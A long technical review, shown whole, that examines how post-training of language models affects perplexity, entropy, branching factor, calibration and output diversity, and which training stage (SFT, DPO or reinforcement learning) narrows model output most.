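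Psychologists also use surprisal to predict how long people look at each word, because less predictable words usually take longer to read. Kuribayashi and colleagues measured how much surprisal improves a prediction of reading time that already uses the length and frequency of the words. They conclude that instruction tuning often makes models worse at predicting reading time, but when they used surprisal, the instruction-tuned version did better in 8 of the 10 Llama 2 and Falcon comparisons. When they used the entropy of the next word instead, it did worse in all six Llama 2 comparisons.

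A model can predict reading times better while predicting text worse. Among the base models, those with higher perplexity predicted reading times better, probably because the best models can guess words that surprise human readers. Instruction-tuned models have higher perplexity than base models, but in 32 of 34 tests they predicted reading times worse than the base-model trend would suggest for their perplexity. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) likewise found that training models to match reading times made them worse at predicting the next word.

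### Pitfalls in comparing two models

Developers train assistants on conversations in a fixed template that marks where each turn begins and who is speaking, so a plain document is an unusual input for an assistant. Adding a template or an instruction may help, but then the assistant and the base model no longer have the same context. Momen and colleagues gave both kinds of model plain sentences. Kang and colleagues told the instruction-tuned models to simulate a user and gave the base models only the conversation, so their comparison includes the effect of the prompt. Kuribayashi and colleagues repeated their reading-time tests with an instruction to predict the next word, and Binz and colleagues tried several prompt formats. The main results did not change in either study.

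The format matters most at the start of a text. Instruction-tuned models often give high probability to openings such as "Sure, here is my answer", so Kuribayashi and colleagues left out the first word of each sentence. If a poor start adds 10 bits, it raises the average by 0.5 bits per token in a 20-token sentence but by only 0.005 in a 2,048-token passage. Zheng and colleagues used passages of that length, so a poor start can't explain the losses they found.

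Short contexts also raise perplexity for both models. Momen and colleagues scored each sentence separately, and the smallest GPT-2 had a perplexity of 73 on academic writing and 134 on conversation. Kuribayashi and colleagues also used only the context within each sentence, which helps explain why their figures are much higher than those for Wikipedia and web pages.

A base model and its post-trained version normally use the same tokenizer, so their perplexities are comparable. It is harder to compare how much post-training worsens prediction in different model families, because even the percentage increase in perplexity depends on the unit. Suppose a text has 1.3 tokens per word, and post-training raises its surprisal from 4 to 4.5 bits per token. Perplexity per token rises by 41%. Surprisal per word rises from 5.2 to 5.85 bits, so perplexity per word rises by 57%. The Qwen3 increases would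 therefore look larger per word. Dividing the total surprisal by the number of bytes in the text avoids the problem, since the byte count doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

Overlap between the test text and the training data can also distort the comparison. If post-training makes a model forget passages it had memorised, its perplexity on those passages rises even if it predicts new text as well as before. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by including recent news articles and preprints in their tests, and the post-trained models did worse on those too.

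Finally, a few very surprising tokens can account for much of a model's average surprisal. If post-training makes one token in a hundred a million times less likely and leaves the others unchanged, the average rises by 0.2 bits and perplexity by 15%. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* notes that a new word raises perplexity most in short texts, which give the model little context. Reporting the median surprisal, or the share of tokens that each model predicts better, would show whether a loss is widespread or comes from a few tokens.

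### What does this mean for the perplexity gap?

When a post-trained model scores the text, its higher log loss on human writing widens the perplexity gap between human and machine text. Ren, Wu and Liu used such a model, Llama-2-13B-Chat, in their comparison. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that its loss on human text was 0.4 to 0.7 bits per word higher than the base model's. The loss on mathematics and programming solutions could be quite different.

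The effect disappears when a base model scores the text. Dugan and colleagues scored every text with base models, and chat text still had lower perplexity than base text. That difference must come from the texts, including how they were sampled.

We also can't tell from a higher log loss on human text whether a model's own text has become easier to predict. In the four-word language, the flatter and sharper models both predict human text worse than the perfect model, but only the sharper model's text is easier to predict.

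## Does post-training sharpen or flatten the model's predictions?

Post-training makes a model's predictions much sharper when it continues its own text. On human text the change is much smaller, and by one measure the predictions may flatten slightly. The sharpening makes a post-trained model's text easier for that model to predict, but how much easier varies a lot with the task, the prompt and the sampling rule.

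### Own text and human text

Li and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of Llama 2 base models and their RLHF versions on two kinds of text. The first was human text from eleven collections, including the nine in the perplexity test. The second was each model's own continuations of passages from those collections, sampled with p = 0.9.

The RLHF model gave its most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on its own text. The base model's average was well below 0.7 on both kinds of text. A token probability of 0.9 corresponds to a surprisal of 0.15 bits, and 0.7 corresponds to 0.51 bits.

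The researchers also counted how many tokens had a probability above one in 100 million at each step. On their own text, the RLHF models had far fewer such tokens than the base models, but on human text they had slightly more. The base models' counts differed much less between the two kinds of text.

The count is a weak measure of sharpness because very unlikely tokens add as much to it as likely ones. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 evenly among 100 others. It has 101 possible tokens and an entropy of 1.13 bits. The perfect model of the four-word language has only four possible tokens, but its entropy is 1.75 bits. A slightly higher count on human text therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the predictions are flatter overall.

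Human text can also become harder to predict without the model's predictions becoming sharper or flatter. If a model of the four-word language swapped the probabilities of the two most common words, its entropy would still be 1.75 bits, but its log loss would rise from 1.75 to 2 bits. Something similar probably happened to Llama 2 Chat, which ranked the correct word lower than its base model did in the Shannon game.

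The RLHF models also had lower perplexity on their own text than the base models had on theirs, the reverse of the result on human text. But the same sampling rule can produce much more varied text from one kind of model than from the other. With p = 0.9, 81% of the four-token sequences in the 70B base model's answers were unique, compared with 44% for the RLHF version. Lowering p to 0.7 for the base model reduced its share to 49%. Li and colleagues found that the base model was still less confident than the RLHF model when their outputs were about equally diverse, and even on its own greedy output, so the sampling rule can't explain the whole difference.

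The base model also seems to anticipate RLHF text better than the RLHF model anticipates base-model text. The researchers trained linear predictors on the internal activations of Llama 2 7B and its RLHF version to guess tokens up to three steps beyond the next one. Predictors using the base model's activations did better on RLHF text than those using the RLHF model's activations did on base-model text. This may partly explain why chat text has low perplexity under base models that did not write it.

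### The branching factor

Yang and colleagues measured the sharpening on a wider range of tasks. They picture all the answers a model might give as paths through a tree. A tree with $N$ levels and $B$ equally likely branches at every point has $B^N$ paths. A real model's branches are not equally likely, so they take the exponential of the total entropy as the effective number of paths and solve for $B$:

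$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

Here $Y_{1:N}$ is an answer of $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$. The average surprisal of a long sample is close to its entropy, so the branching factor is roughly the perplexity of the model's own text under the probabilities that generated it.

They estimated it as follows:

1. Sample 50 answers to each prompt at temperature 1 with p = 0.9.
2. For a short answer, calculate the entropy of the truncated distribution at every step and average over the answer. For a long one, average the surprisal of the chosen tokens instead, which needs much less computation.
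3. Average the results for the 50 answers and take the exponential.
4. Average over the prompts in the task.

They recommend switching to the calculation that needs less compute somewhere between 20 and 50 tokens. A limited number of samples misses some rare, high-entropy answers, so they treat the absolute values as lower bounds and trust the ratio between a base model and its post-trained version more.

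The tasks were exam questions, news articles, stories, writing about a topic while avoiding banned words, and continuing random strings of tokens. Post-training typically divided the branching factor by two to five, a drop of about 1 to 2.3 bits per token. The largest drop was from about 12 to about 1.2, or 3.3 bits. The paper's abstract gives these two values for the first positions in an answer, while an appendix describes them as averages.

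The ratio reached 10 for random strings and was smallest overall for OLMo-2. The post-trained OLMo-2 model was the version after DPO. Among the Llama models, post-training affected the branching factor far more than model size, generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

Truncation can distort these ratios. With p = 0.9, the imaginary model with 101 possible tokens would keep only its most likely one, so its entropy would fall from 1.13 bits to zero. The four-word model would keep all four words, so its entropy would stay at 1.75 bits. The ratio between their branching factors would rise from about 1.5 to 3.4, although neither model had changed. If the base model had the longer tail, truncation could shrink the ratio.

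The prompts also put the base models at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues used the official chat templates for the post-trained models, which signal that an answer comes next. A base model might reasonably continue a request for a story with the story, another request or a forum comment. Some of its extra entropy therefore comes from uncertainty about the kind of document it is continuing. This uncertainty probably matters most in the first few tokens.

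Two models can have the same average branching factor but become predictable at different points in the text. For example, a model that chooses between two equally likely tokens twice has an average branching factor of 2. So does a model that chooses among four equally likely tokens and then has only one possible next token.

### How much does the drop vary?

In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) measured the branching factor for three newer pairs of models. They generated 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task, with temperature 1 and k = 100. They turned off the Qwen model's "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

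| Task | Qwen3 8B, base → instruct | Llama 3.1 8B, base → instruct | Gemma 3 12B, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.23 → 1.16 | 5.31 → 1.51 | 4.98 → 1.15 |
| Coding | 2.08 → 1.21 | 4.96 → 1.27 | 3.24 → 1.04 |
| Sentence completion | 4.20 → 1.55 | 7.80 → 2.53 | 9.49 → 1.71 |
| Stories | 4.03 → 2.11 | 8.24 → 3.07 | 8.68 → 2.16 |

The branching factor fell in all twelve comparisons, by 6% to 82%. The drop was smallest for Qwen3 on mathematics because its base model was already very predictable there. Its pretraining data may have included a lot of worked mathematics in a similar style.

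The instruct models' stories had higher branching factors than their mathematics or code, so perplexity depends heavily on the task even after post-training. Llama's instruct model averaged about 1.6 bits of entropy per token in a story and about 0.3 in a piece of code.

A model can have fewer choices per token but as much total entropy per answer, if its answers are longer. Cheng and colleagues added up the entropy over complete answers. For Gemma's stories, the total rose by 29% after post-training, while the branching factor fell by 75%. For Qwen's stories, the total hardly changed. Perplexity is an average per token, so these stories would still have low perplexity.

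The gap between base and instruct models nearly disappeared in one of the tests by Yang and colleagues. They gave models science and mathematics questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, with worked examples in the prompt, and sampled at temperature 0.6 with p = 0.9. Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and its instruct version 1.28, a difference of 0.03 bits per token. For Llama-3.1-8B, the values were 1.35 and 1.31.

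Worked examples show the base model what format to follow, and a low temperature sharpens its predictions further. The test changed both conditions, so it can't separate their effects. However, the gap on MMLU remained large in the main experiments at temperature 1, which also included prompts with examples, so the lower temperature probably accounts for much of the difference. In settings like this, a base model could predict its own text almost as well as an assistant predicts its own.

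Models with similar branching factors were not equally consistent. When Yang and colleagues repeatedly drew one answer per question, accuracy had a standard deviation of 27.8 for the 70B base model and 16.4 for its instruct version. Two models trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 both had a branching factor of 1.23, but their standard deviations were 14.3 and 27.1. The researchers call the branching factor a strong predictor of this variation, but these cases suggest that it leaves much of the variation unexplained. Most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict, so averaging over tokens can hide the few choices that determine the answer.

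A sharper model should also be less sensitive to the sampling rule, since the rule has fewer plausible tokens to exclude. On the same kind of questions, moving from temperature 0.6 with p = 0.9 to plain sampling cut the accuracy of the 70B base model by 19%, from 78.0 to 63.5, but cut that of the instruct version by only 3%. The 8B base model lost 31% and its instruct version 20%. Yang and colleagues describe losses below 10% as typical for post-trained models, but the 8B instruct model lost twice that, so its text probably still depends noticeably on the sampling rule.

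### Entropy and log loss on the same prompts

Cao and colleagues compared entropy with log loss on human text, without truncation, for the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They started both versions from the same human-written openings.

Before post-training, the models' entropy was higher than their log loss. In Qwen2.5 and Llama 2, instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised log loss. In the largest models, entropy ended up below log loss, so plain samples went from less predictable than human text to more predictable. Post-training must have caused that reversal, because the sampling rule and the prompts stayed the same.

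Post-training lowered entropy and raised log loss more in larger Qwen2.5 models, but this pattern did not hold across model families. The developers may have trained each size differently, so the comparison can't show whether size itself was responsible.

Llama 3 was an exception, because instruction tuning appeared to move its entropy further above its log loss. Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in the tokenizer configuration, since other people had reported similar problems with these models. Yang and colleagues found much lower entropy in instruct models from the Llama 3 family, as did Cheng and colleagues, which supports that suspicion. But those experiments used truncated sampling and prompts that asked for an answer, so a Llama 3 instruct model could in principle still drift into high-entropy text when it continues an article by plain sampling.

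In Kang and colleagues' results for conversation, human turns had much higher surprisal than the model's own turns only when the model was instruction-tuned. These results are closer to those for Qwen2.5 and Llama 2.

### Why does entropy rise in some studies and fall in others?

Cao and colleagues found that base models' entropy rose as their output got longer. But Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually fell in both base and post-trained models, even when the prompt was a random string. The two results seem to conflict.

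The most likely explanation is truncation. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 excludes tokens that together hold up to 10% of the probability at each step. Plain sampling would draw up to 100 such tokens per 1,000, on average. Without these tokens and the drift they cause, the text stays closer to the model's predictions, and its earlier words make the next ones easier to predict. Basu and colleagues saw both outcomes in GPT-2, depending on how strict the truncation was.

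An experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this explanation. They replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's answer with random tokens and let the model continue. In three pairs of base and post-trained models, the branching factor jumped where the random tokens ended, then generally fell again as the model added its own text. In the post-trained models, it started lower and fell again faster. The results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct were less clear because its branching factor stayed at only about 1.1 to 1.4, where small errors in the estimate could change the shape of the curve.

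The random tokens stand in for the unlikely tokens that plain sampling occasionally produces. One such token would probably have only a brief effect, but plain sampling keeps producing them, so entropy could continue to rise. The experiment does not test this directly, because it inserts a whole block of random tokens at once. A direct test would generate text from the same model and prompts with and without truncation, and measure the entropy of the full distribution in both cases.

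More realistic surprises also raised the branching factor. In one set of prompts, a model had a plan for moving a fragile package with a warehouse robot. It then received a progress report, a warning that a cart was blocking the corridor, or a string of random characters. The warning and the random characters led to a higher branching factor than the progress report, although the difference was small for the most heavily post-trained models. Banning certain words in a writing task could also raise the branching factor, so a more detailed prompt does not always make the answer more predictable.

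Cheng and colleagues, truncating to the top 100 tokens, also found that entropy fell in base models. It was steadier in the post-trained models. In 11 of 12 comparisons, post-training raised the correlation between an answer's length and its entropy per token. For Qwen3 on coding, the correlation went from −0.41 to 0.61, so longer programs tended to be more predictable per token in the base model but less predictable in the instruct model.

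Part of the decline in the base models could occur because the average at each position includes only answers that have not yet ended. If a base model gets stuck repeating itself, it may continue until the 4,000-token limit, so repetitive answers would make up a growing share of the answers being averaged.

The length trend therefore depends on more than post-training. The trend also affects comparisons between models, because a model that writes longer answers has more tokens from late positions. Yang and colleagues controlled for this by comparing models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with ordinary Llama 3 instruct models at the same positions. The reasoning models had lower branching factors throughout, including at the start, so their longer answers do not fully explain the difference.

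### Do style markers show the same change?

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) argues that post-training does not cause the typical style of AI writing. The study covers 17 models, including four small models trained for the study. For each of 24 style markers, such as bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", it divides the marker's frequency in a model's output by its frequency in a large sample of pretraining text. A ratio of 1 means the model uses the marker as often as the pretraining text does.

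Only four comparisons involve a base model and an instruct version:

| Model | Mean ratio, base | Mean ratio, instruct | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that post-training neither creates nor worsens the effect. The data don't support a claim that strong. A p-value of 0.26 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time, not that the two models are the same. In three of the four pairs, the mean ratio more than doubled.

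The means are also unstable because a few rare markers dominate them. OLMo's instruct model used headings about 2,097 times as often as the reference text, which accounts for roughly five sixths of its mean. Outliers also inflate the means of base models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" 178 times as often as the reference text, which accounts for more than half of its mean. The model may have learned this phrase from web text published after ChatGPT's release. If so, some of the assistant style in newer base models comes indirectly from the post-training of older models. The Mistral comparison also mismatches versions, pairing version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the instruct model.

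The study's abstract also reports that instruction-tuned systems "systematically collapse language entropy". This could be consistent with the other claim if base models' entropy had collapsed just as much. But the study measured how often markers appear, not the entropy of the existing models' predictions. Two models can use bullet points at the same rate even if one is far more certain about every word between them, so the results don't contradict the large drops in branching factor.

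Mahapatra's explanation for the markers is still plausible. All 15 prompts ask for an explanation or analysis of a topic such as remote work or climate change, while the reference text contains every kind of document. Formal essays use "in conclusion" more often than web text does overall. A base model that follows the prompt should show some of the same shift without any post-training.

Another study of surface features found a more consistent effect. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, 

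a 2026 comparison of eight base models with their instruct versions, the instruct version's responses shared more sentence structure with the text they were responding to in all eight pairs. They were also closer to it in meaning. If post-training made no difference and the pairs were independent, all eight would move in the same direction less than 1% of the time. But the instruct models' responses also shared more structure with unrelated texts, apparently because they contained more of the structures that the study counts. When the researchers held the structure of the response constant, the base models reused more. Surface features can therefore change consistently after post-training without revealing how the model's predictions changed.

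### Confidence in answers

Researchers also test whether a model's probabilities match how often its answers are right. If a model gives 100 answers a probability of 0.8 each, about 80 should be correct. This test is different from entropy calibration.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used multiple-choice questions from MMLU to compare GPT-4 before and after post-training. Before post-training, the probabilities the model gave its answers closely matched how often those answers were correct. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points after post-training.

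An earlier study of Anthropic's models suggests that sharpening causes much of this kind of error. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that RLHF models' answer probabilities were poorly calibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this. Since temperature doesn't change the order of the answers, the models had mostly been too confident in answers they still ranked sensibly.

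This correction worked when models chose among a few answers, but it could not fix the poorer rankings that post-trained models gave on human text and in psychology experiments.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues later recovered some of the lost information in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) by asking RLHF models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to state their confidence as part of the answer. The stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities. A very sharp next-token distribution can therefore make an assistant's text easy to predict even when the assistant can still express doubt about it.

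## Which stage of post-training narrows the output?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrowed the output more than preference tuning did in most of the pipelines that researchers have measured stage by stage, although people have often blamed RLHF for the sameness of assistants' answers. But preference tuning had the larger effect in one 13-billion-parameter model, and in another pipeline a second round of SFT made answers more varied.

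Many developers publish only a base model and a finished assistant, so outsiders can't measure the stages in between. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which releases a checkpoint after each stage.

### How RLHF got the blame

An early description of narrowed output is the 2022 post *Mysteries of mode collapse*, in which the pseudonymous researcher janus documented strong biases towards particular completions in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, for example, the model heavily favoured 97. Janus assumed that OpenAI had trained the model with RLHF, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had used a form of SFT, fine-tuning the model on highly rated samples.

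Researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture repeated the test in 2023 with the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, they report that the preference for 97 disappeared. Across four random-number prompts, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the two post-trained models. This is weak evidence about prose, since each prompt yields only a single number. One commenter had found the opposite ranking in poetry, where text-davinci-003 seemed much more repetitive than text-davinci-002.

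Early academic work pointed to the preference stage. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF made a model's answers more alike, both for a single prompt and across prompts. They used SFT models as the baseline, so they measured only the diversity lost after SFT. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also listed low entropy as a characteristic of RLHF models.

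In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of the stages by training a series of models in a controlled set-up. They distinguished the diversity of next-token predictions from the diversity of whole outputs, and reported that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently.

Later researchers have attributed the narrowing to different stages for different tasks. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites O'Mahony and colleagues as attributing it to the reward step in creative tasks, and another study as attributing it to DPO in story writing. For reasoning, researchers suspected SFT. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that during SFT, models got better at answering correctly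 on the first try, but the chance that at least one of several tries was correct fell quickly. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not restore that chance.

### Which stage lowers entropy per token?

Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor, a model's effective number of next-token choices, after each stage of three pipelines. The models wrote stories from 11 human-written plots. The third pipeline is a joint effort by two open-source projects, RLHFlow and OpenRLHF.

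| Pipeline | Drop at SFT | Drop at DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |
| RLHFlow/OpenRLHF | 42% | 8% |

SFT had the larger effect in two of the three pipelines. For the OLMo-2 models, Yang and colleagues don't specify whether the DPO percentages are relative to the base model or to the model after SFT. The ranking of the two stages is the same either way. After both stages, the 7B model has 37% or 46% of its original branching factor left, depending on the baseline, and the 13B model has 60% or 63%.

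The 13B result could reflect the model's size or differences in how the developers trained it. With one model of each size and only 11 plots, we can't tell which. OLMo-2 also had an unusually mild overall drop, so its stages may not be typical of models with stronger post-training.

In the RLHFlow/OpenRLHF pipeline, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 at SFT and then to 2.17 at DPO. The output lost 0.79 bits per token at SFT and 0.11 at DPO, so SFT accounts for nearly seven eighths of the total loss. Replacing DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF) also gave 2.17. Because the branching factor approximates the perplexity of a model's own text, these are the most direct measurements of how each stage affects perplexity.

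Iterative DPO kept more of the branching factor than ordinary DPO. It repeats DPO in rounds, collecting new preference judgements on the updated model's answers each time. Yang and colleagues suggest that these fresh answers expose the model to possibilities that a fixed set of preference pairs leaves out. But PPO also trains on fresh answers from the current model, and it narrowed the output as much as ordinary DPO did, so fresh answers alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Yang and colleagues also mention that iterative DPO updates the reference model between rounds, which might matter more.

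### Why can output diversity and entropy disagree?

Most other stage-by-stage studies measure output diversity, meaning how much answers to the same prompt differ. Low entropy per token and low output diversity often occur together, but neither guarantees the other.

Suppose a model's first token selects one of 16 equally likely plots and determines the remaining 499 tokens of the story. The story has 4 bits of entropy, or 0.008 bits per token, so its perplexity is about 1.006. Yet two samples have a 15 in 16 chance of having different plots. A second model always produces the same story but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at every token. Its perplexity is 2, although a reader would find every sample much the same.

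A commenter on *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* recalled something like the second case, a model whose stories all ended in a wedding party. Such a model might have many possible next words at every step, so its entropy per token could look normal even though every story ended the same way.

Yang and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model chooses equally between two near-synonyms. They contrast it with a model that picks one token 99% of the time and otherwise picks another that leads to a very different continuation. They call the second model's outputs highly diverse, even though its branching factor is about 1. Whether those outputs count as diverse depends on the measure, because only about 2% of pairs of samples would differ, so the average distance between samples would also be small.

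The two quantities also diverge in real models. Yang and colleagues compared the branching factor with Distinct-N, the share of unique word sequences in a set of outputs. The correlation was strongly positive, strongly negative or absent, depending on the model and task. Distinct-N is sensitive to output length, which may explain some of this inconsistency.

Measures of output diversity can miss similarities too. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that the emotional arcs of stories and the ways they open became less varied even in models whose post-training was designed to preserve diversity. Choosing an arc or a type of opening may take only a few tokens, so a model could stop producing most of its plots with little change in the average surprisal of its text.

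### Which stage makes answers more alike?

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. To measure semantic diversity, they converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning and averaged the distances between the vectors. For models that reason before answering, they scored only the final answer.

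Olmo 3 has two main lines of post-trained models, Think and Instruct. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but on different data. A third group, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
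|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

In the Think line, almost all of the loss of diversity occurred at SFT. The Instruct line appears to lose diversity more gradually, but its SFT figure combines the effects of two rounds of SFT. The developers started Instruct's SFT from the Think checkpoint, which had already been through SFT and retained only 38% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's own SFT raised this to 62%, with diversity rising on 13 of the 15 tasks and falling on IFEval and WildBench.

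The same method therefore lowered diversity in one round and raised it in the next. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Think's SFT used about 2.3 million examples written by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's SFT used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. Retraining a model whose output is already narrow might also increase diversity for reasons that have little to do with the variety of the new examples.

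DPO then removed much of the diversity that Instruct had regained, although its effect varied widely by task. The loss was 63% of the base level on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, and 2% on WildBench, a collection of real user requests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, diversity rose by 21%. In story writing, the easiest task to compare with the results of Yang and colleagues, SFT accounted for a loss of 56% in the Think line and 49% in the Instruct line, while DPO accounted for only 6% and 9%.

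RL-Zero's 93% is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning hardly narrows a model, because training that barely affects behaviour will naturally preserve diversity, and most of these models also changed little in other ways. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. A judge model rated their stories about as highly as the base model's.

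One RL-Zero model is a better test. After longer training on code, it solved 66.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, on the first try, while the base model solved 1.6%. The RL-Zero model's answers were still slightly more diverse than the base model's. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve performance greatly without making the full set of answers more alike, at least on this benchmark.

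#### More varied words, fewer different answers

Semantic diversity fell in both main lines, but lexical diversity rose on average from 0.43 to about 0.58. This second measure counts unique word sequences, adjusted for length. In stories by the Think model, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models express the same content in varied wording.

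Some of the increase in lexical diversity may reflect only that post-trained models avoid loops. Base models tend to loop at low temperatures, which would lower their lexical diversity. On GSM8K, though, lexical diversity fell in both lines.

Part of the semantic loss also occurs because the model gives fewer wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct answers, less than a tenth of the loss remained on HumanEval, a coding test, compared with around 60% on mathematics and 83% on IFEval, which tests following instructions about format. Fewer mistakes can account for much of the narrowing in code, but they can't explain it in stories, which have no single correct answer.

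The researchers made the Think models answer directly to test whether writing out the reasoning causes the narrowing. They report that this did not restore diversity on any task. Their detailed results support that conclusion for mathematics and code, but not for summaries. For summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's diversity was 0.161 with reasoning and 0.323 without, close to the base model's 0.353. Diversity also more than doubled for news summaries. Quality fell sharply, so the extra variety may have come mostly from worse summaries, but the format clearly affected diversity on this task.

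#### A measure based on surprisal

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, used a language model to measure diversity. They gave ten answers to the same prompt to a base model, Qwen2.5-3B, one after another. If the answers are alike, the later ones become easier to predict from the earlier ones. The score is

$$D = \frac{a_n}{\mathrm{PPL}}$$

where $a_n$ is the surprisal per byte of the last answer, given the prompt and all the others, and PPL is the average perplexity per byte of the answers when the model sees each one alone with the prompt. Dividing by perplexity prevents random noise from getting a high score.

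They applied this to OLMo-2 7B, the smaller of the two OLMo-2 models that Yang and colleagues tested. The answers were plain samples of at most 100 tokens. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, and NoveltyBench, which tests how many meaningfully different answers a model can give.

| Prompts | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (150) | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
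| NoveltyBench (39) | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

SFT accounts for about three quarters of the total drop on AlpacaEval and slightly under two thirds on NoveltyBench. DPO accounts for most of the rest, and RLVR adds very little. Yang and colleagues found the same ranking for the same model, using different prompts and a different measure.

The evidence for the DPO step is clearer on NoveltyBench, where the corrected p-value is 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. Khoriaty and colleagues list a corrected p-value of 1.0 for the same step on AlpacaEval in their table, but describe the difference as significant in the text. The 1.0 is probably a mistake, given how large and consistent the difference is over 150 prompts.

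The score depends on both how similar the answers are and how predictable each one is on its own. For ten answers with nothing in common, it would be 0.50 if each averaged 1 bit per byte and 0.40 if each averaged 0.6. Some of the drop could therefore come from lower perplexity alone. The researchers report that answers from each later stage were more predictable than the base model's once the scorer was given at least one other answer. They make no such claim for the first answer, which corresponds to ordinary perplexity.

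### Is it the method or the data?

These studies can show when a model narrowed, but they can't show that SFT as a method narrows output more than DPO does, because the two stages also use different data. In Olmo 3's Think line, SFT used more than ten times as many examples as DPO used preference pairs. With a small, varied set of SFT examples and a huge set of preference pairs, DPO might have narrowed the output more.

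The order of the stages also affects which one appears responsible for the lost diversity. Suppose SFT and DPO would each remove 60% of a base model's diversity if applied alone, but the two together could remove no more than 65%. Whichever came first would appear responsible for nearly all of the loss. Something like this may have happened in Olmo 3, where the Think and Instruct lines ended at 38% and 34% despite losing diversity at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the data determine when and how sharply a model narrows but have less influence on how narrow it ends up. This remains a guess because there are only two lines, and one started from a checkpoint of the other.

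Khoriaty and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, used chat templates only for the post-trained checkpoints, which also complicates the comparison between the base model and the SFT model. Karouzos and colleagues cite research showing that chat templates can themselves reduce diversity, so some of the apparent effect of SFT may come from the template. The comparison between SFT and DPO does not have this problem, because both checkpoints use a template.

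Temperature choice is less of a concern for the Olmo 3 results. The base model's semantic diversity averaged 0.368 at its recommended settings and 0.323 at the settings used in the study, a difference much too small to explain a 62% loss. But neither setting samples from the model's unaltered probabilities, so the results can't show how much each stage changed their entropy.

A cleaner experiment would train several copies of one base model on the same prompts and answers, some with SFT and some with DPO, then repeat this with answers from one source and from many. Measuring entropy per token and output diversity, with the same prompt format throughout, would separate the effects of the method from the effects of the data.

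Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, ran part of such a test by varying how many sources supplied the machine-written text for fine-tuning. Text from diverse sources helped the models keep a broader range of outputs. This supports the idea that the two-teacher data contributed to the large SFT loss in the Think line, but we can't infer from it whether more varied preference data would make DPO narrow the output less.

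## Why does post-training concentrate probability?

Post-training can concentrate probability in several ways, though none makes this inevitable. More than one probably operates in any given assistant. The simplest is that SFT teaches a model to imitate predictable answers, which fits the large drops at SFT in most pipelines. Preference tuning can add to this through its objective, raters' taste for familiar text and side effects of DPO.

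### Imitating a narrow set of answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises log loss on example answers, which is lowest when the model's distribution matches the source's. A model that matched the source perfectly would therefore have the same entropy. If the source is another assistant whose text has low entropy, the model should learn to write low-entropy text too.

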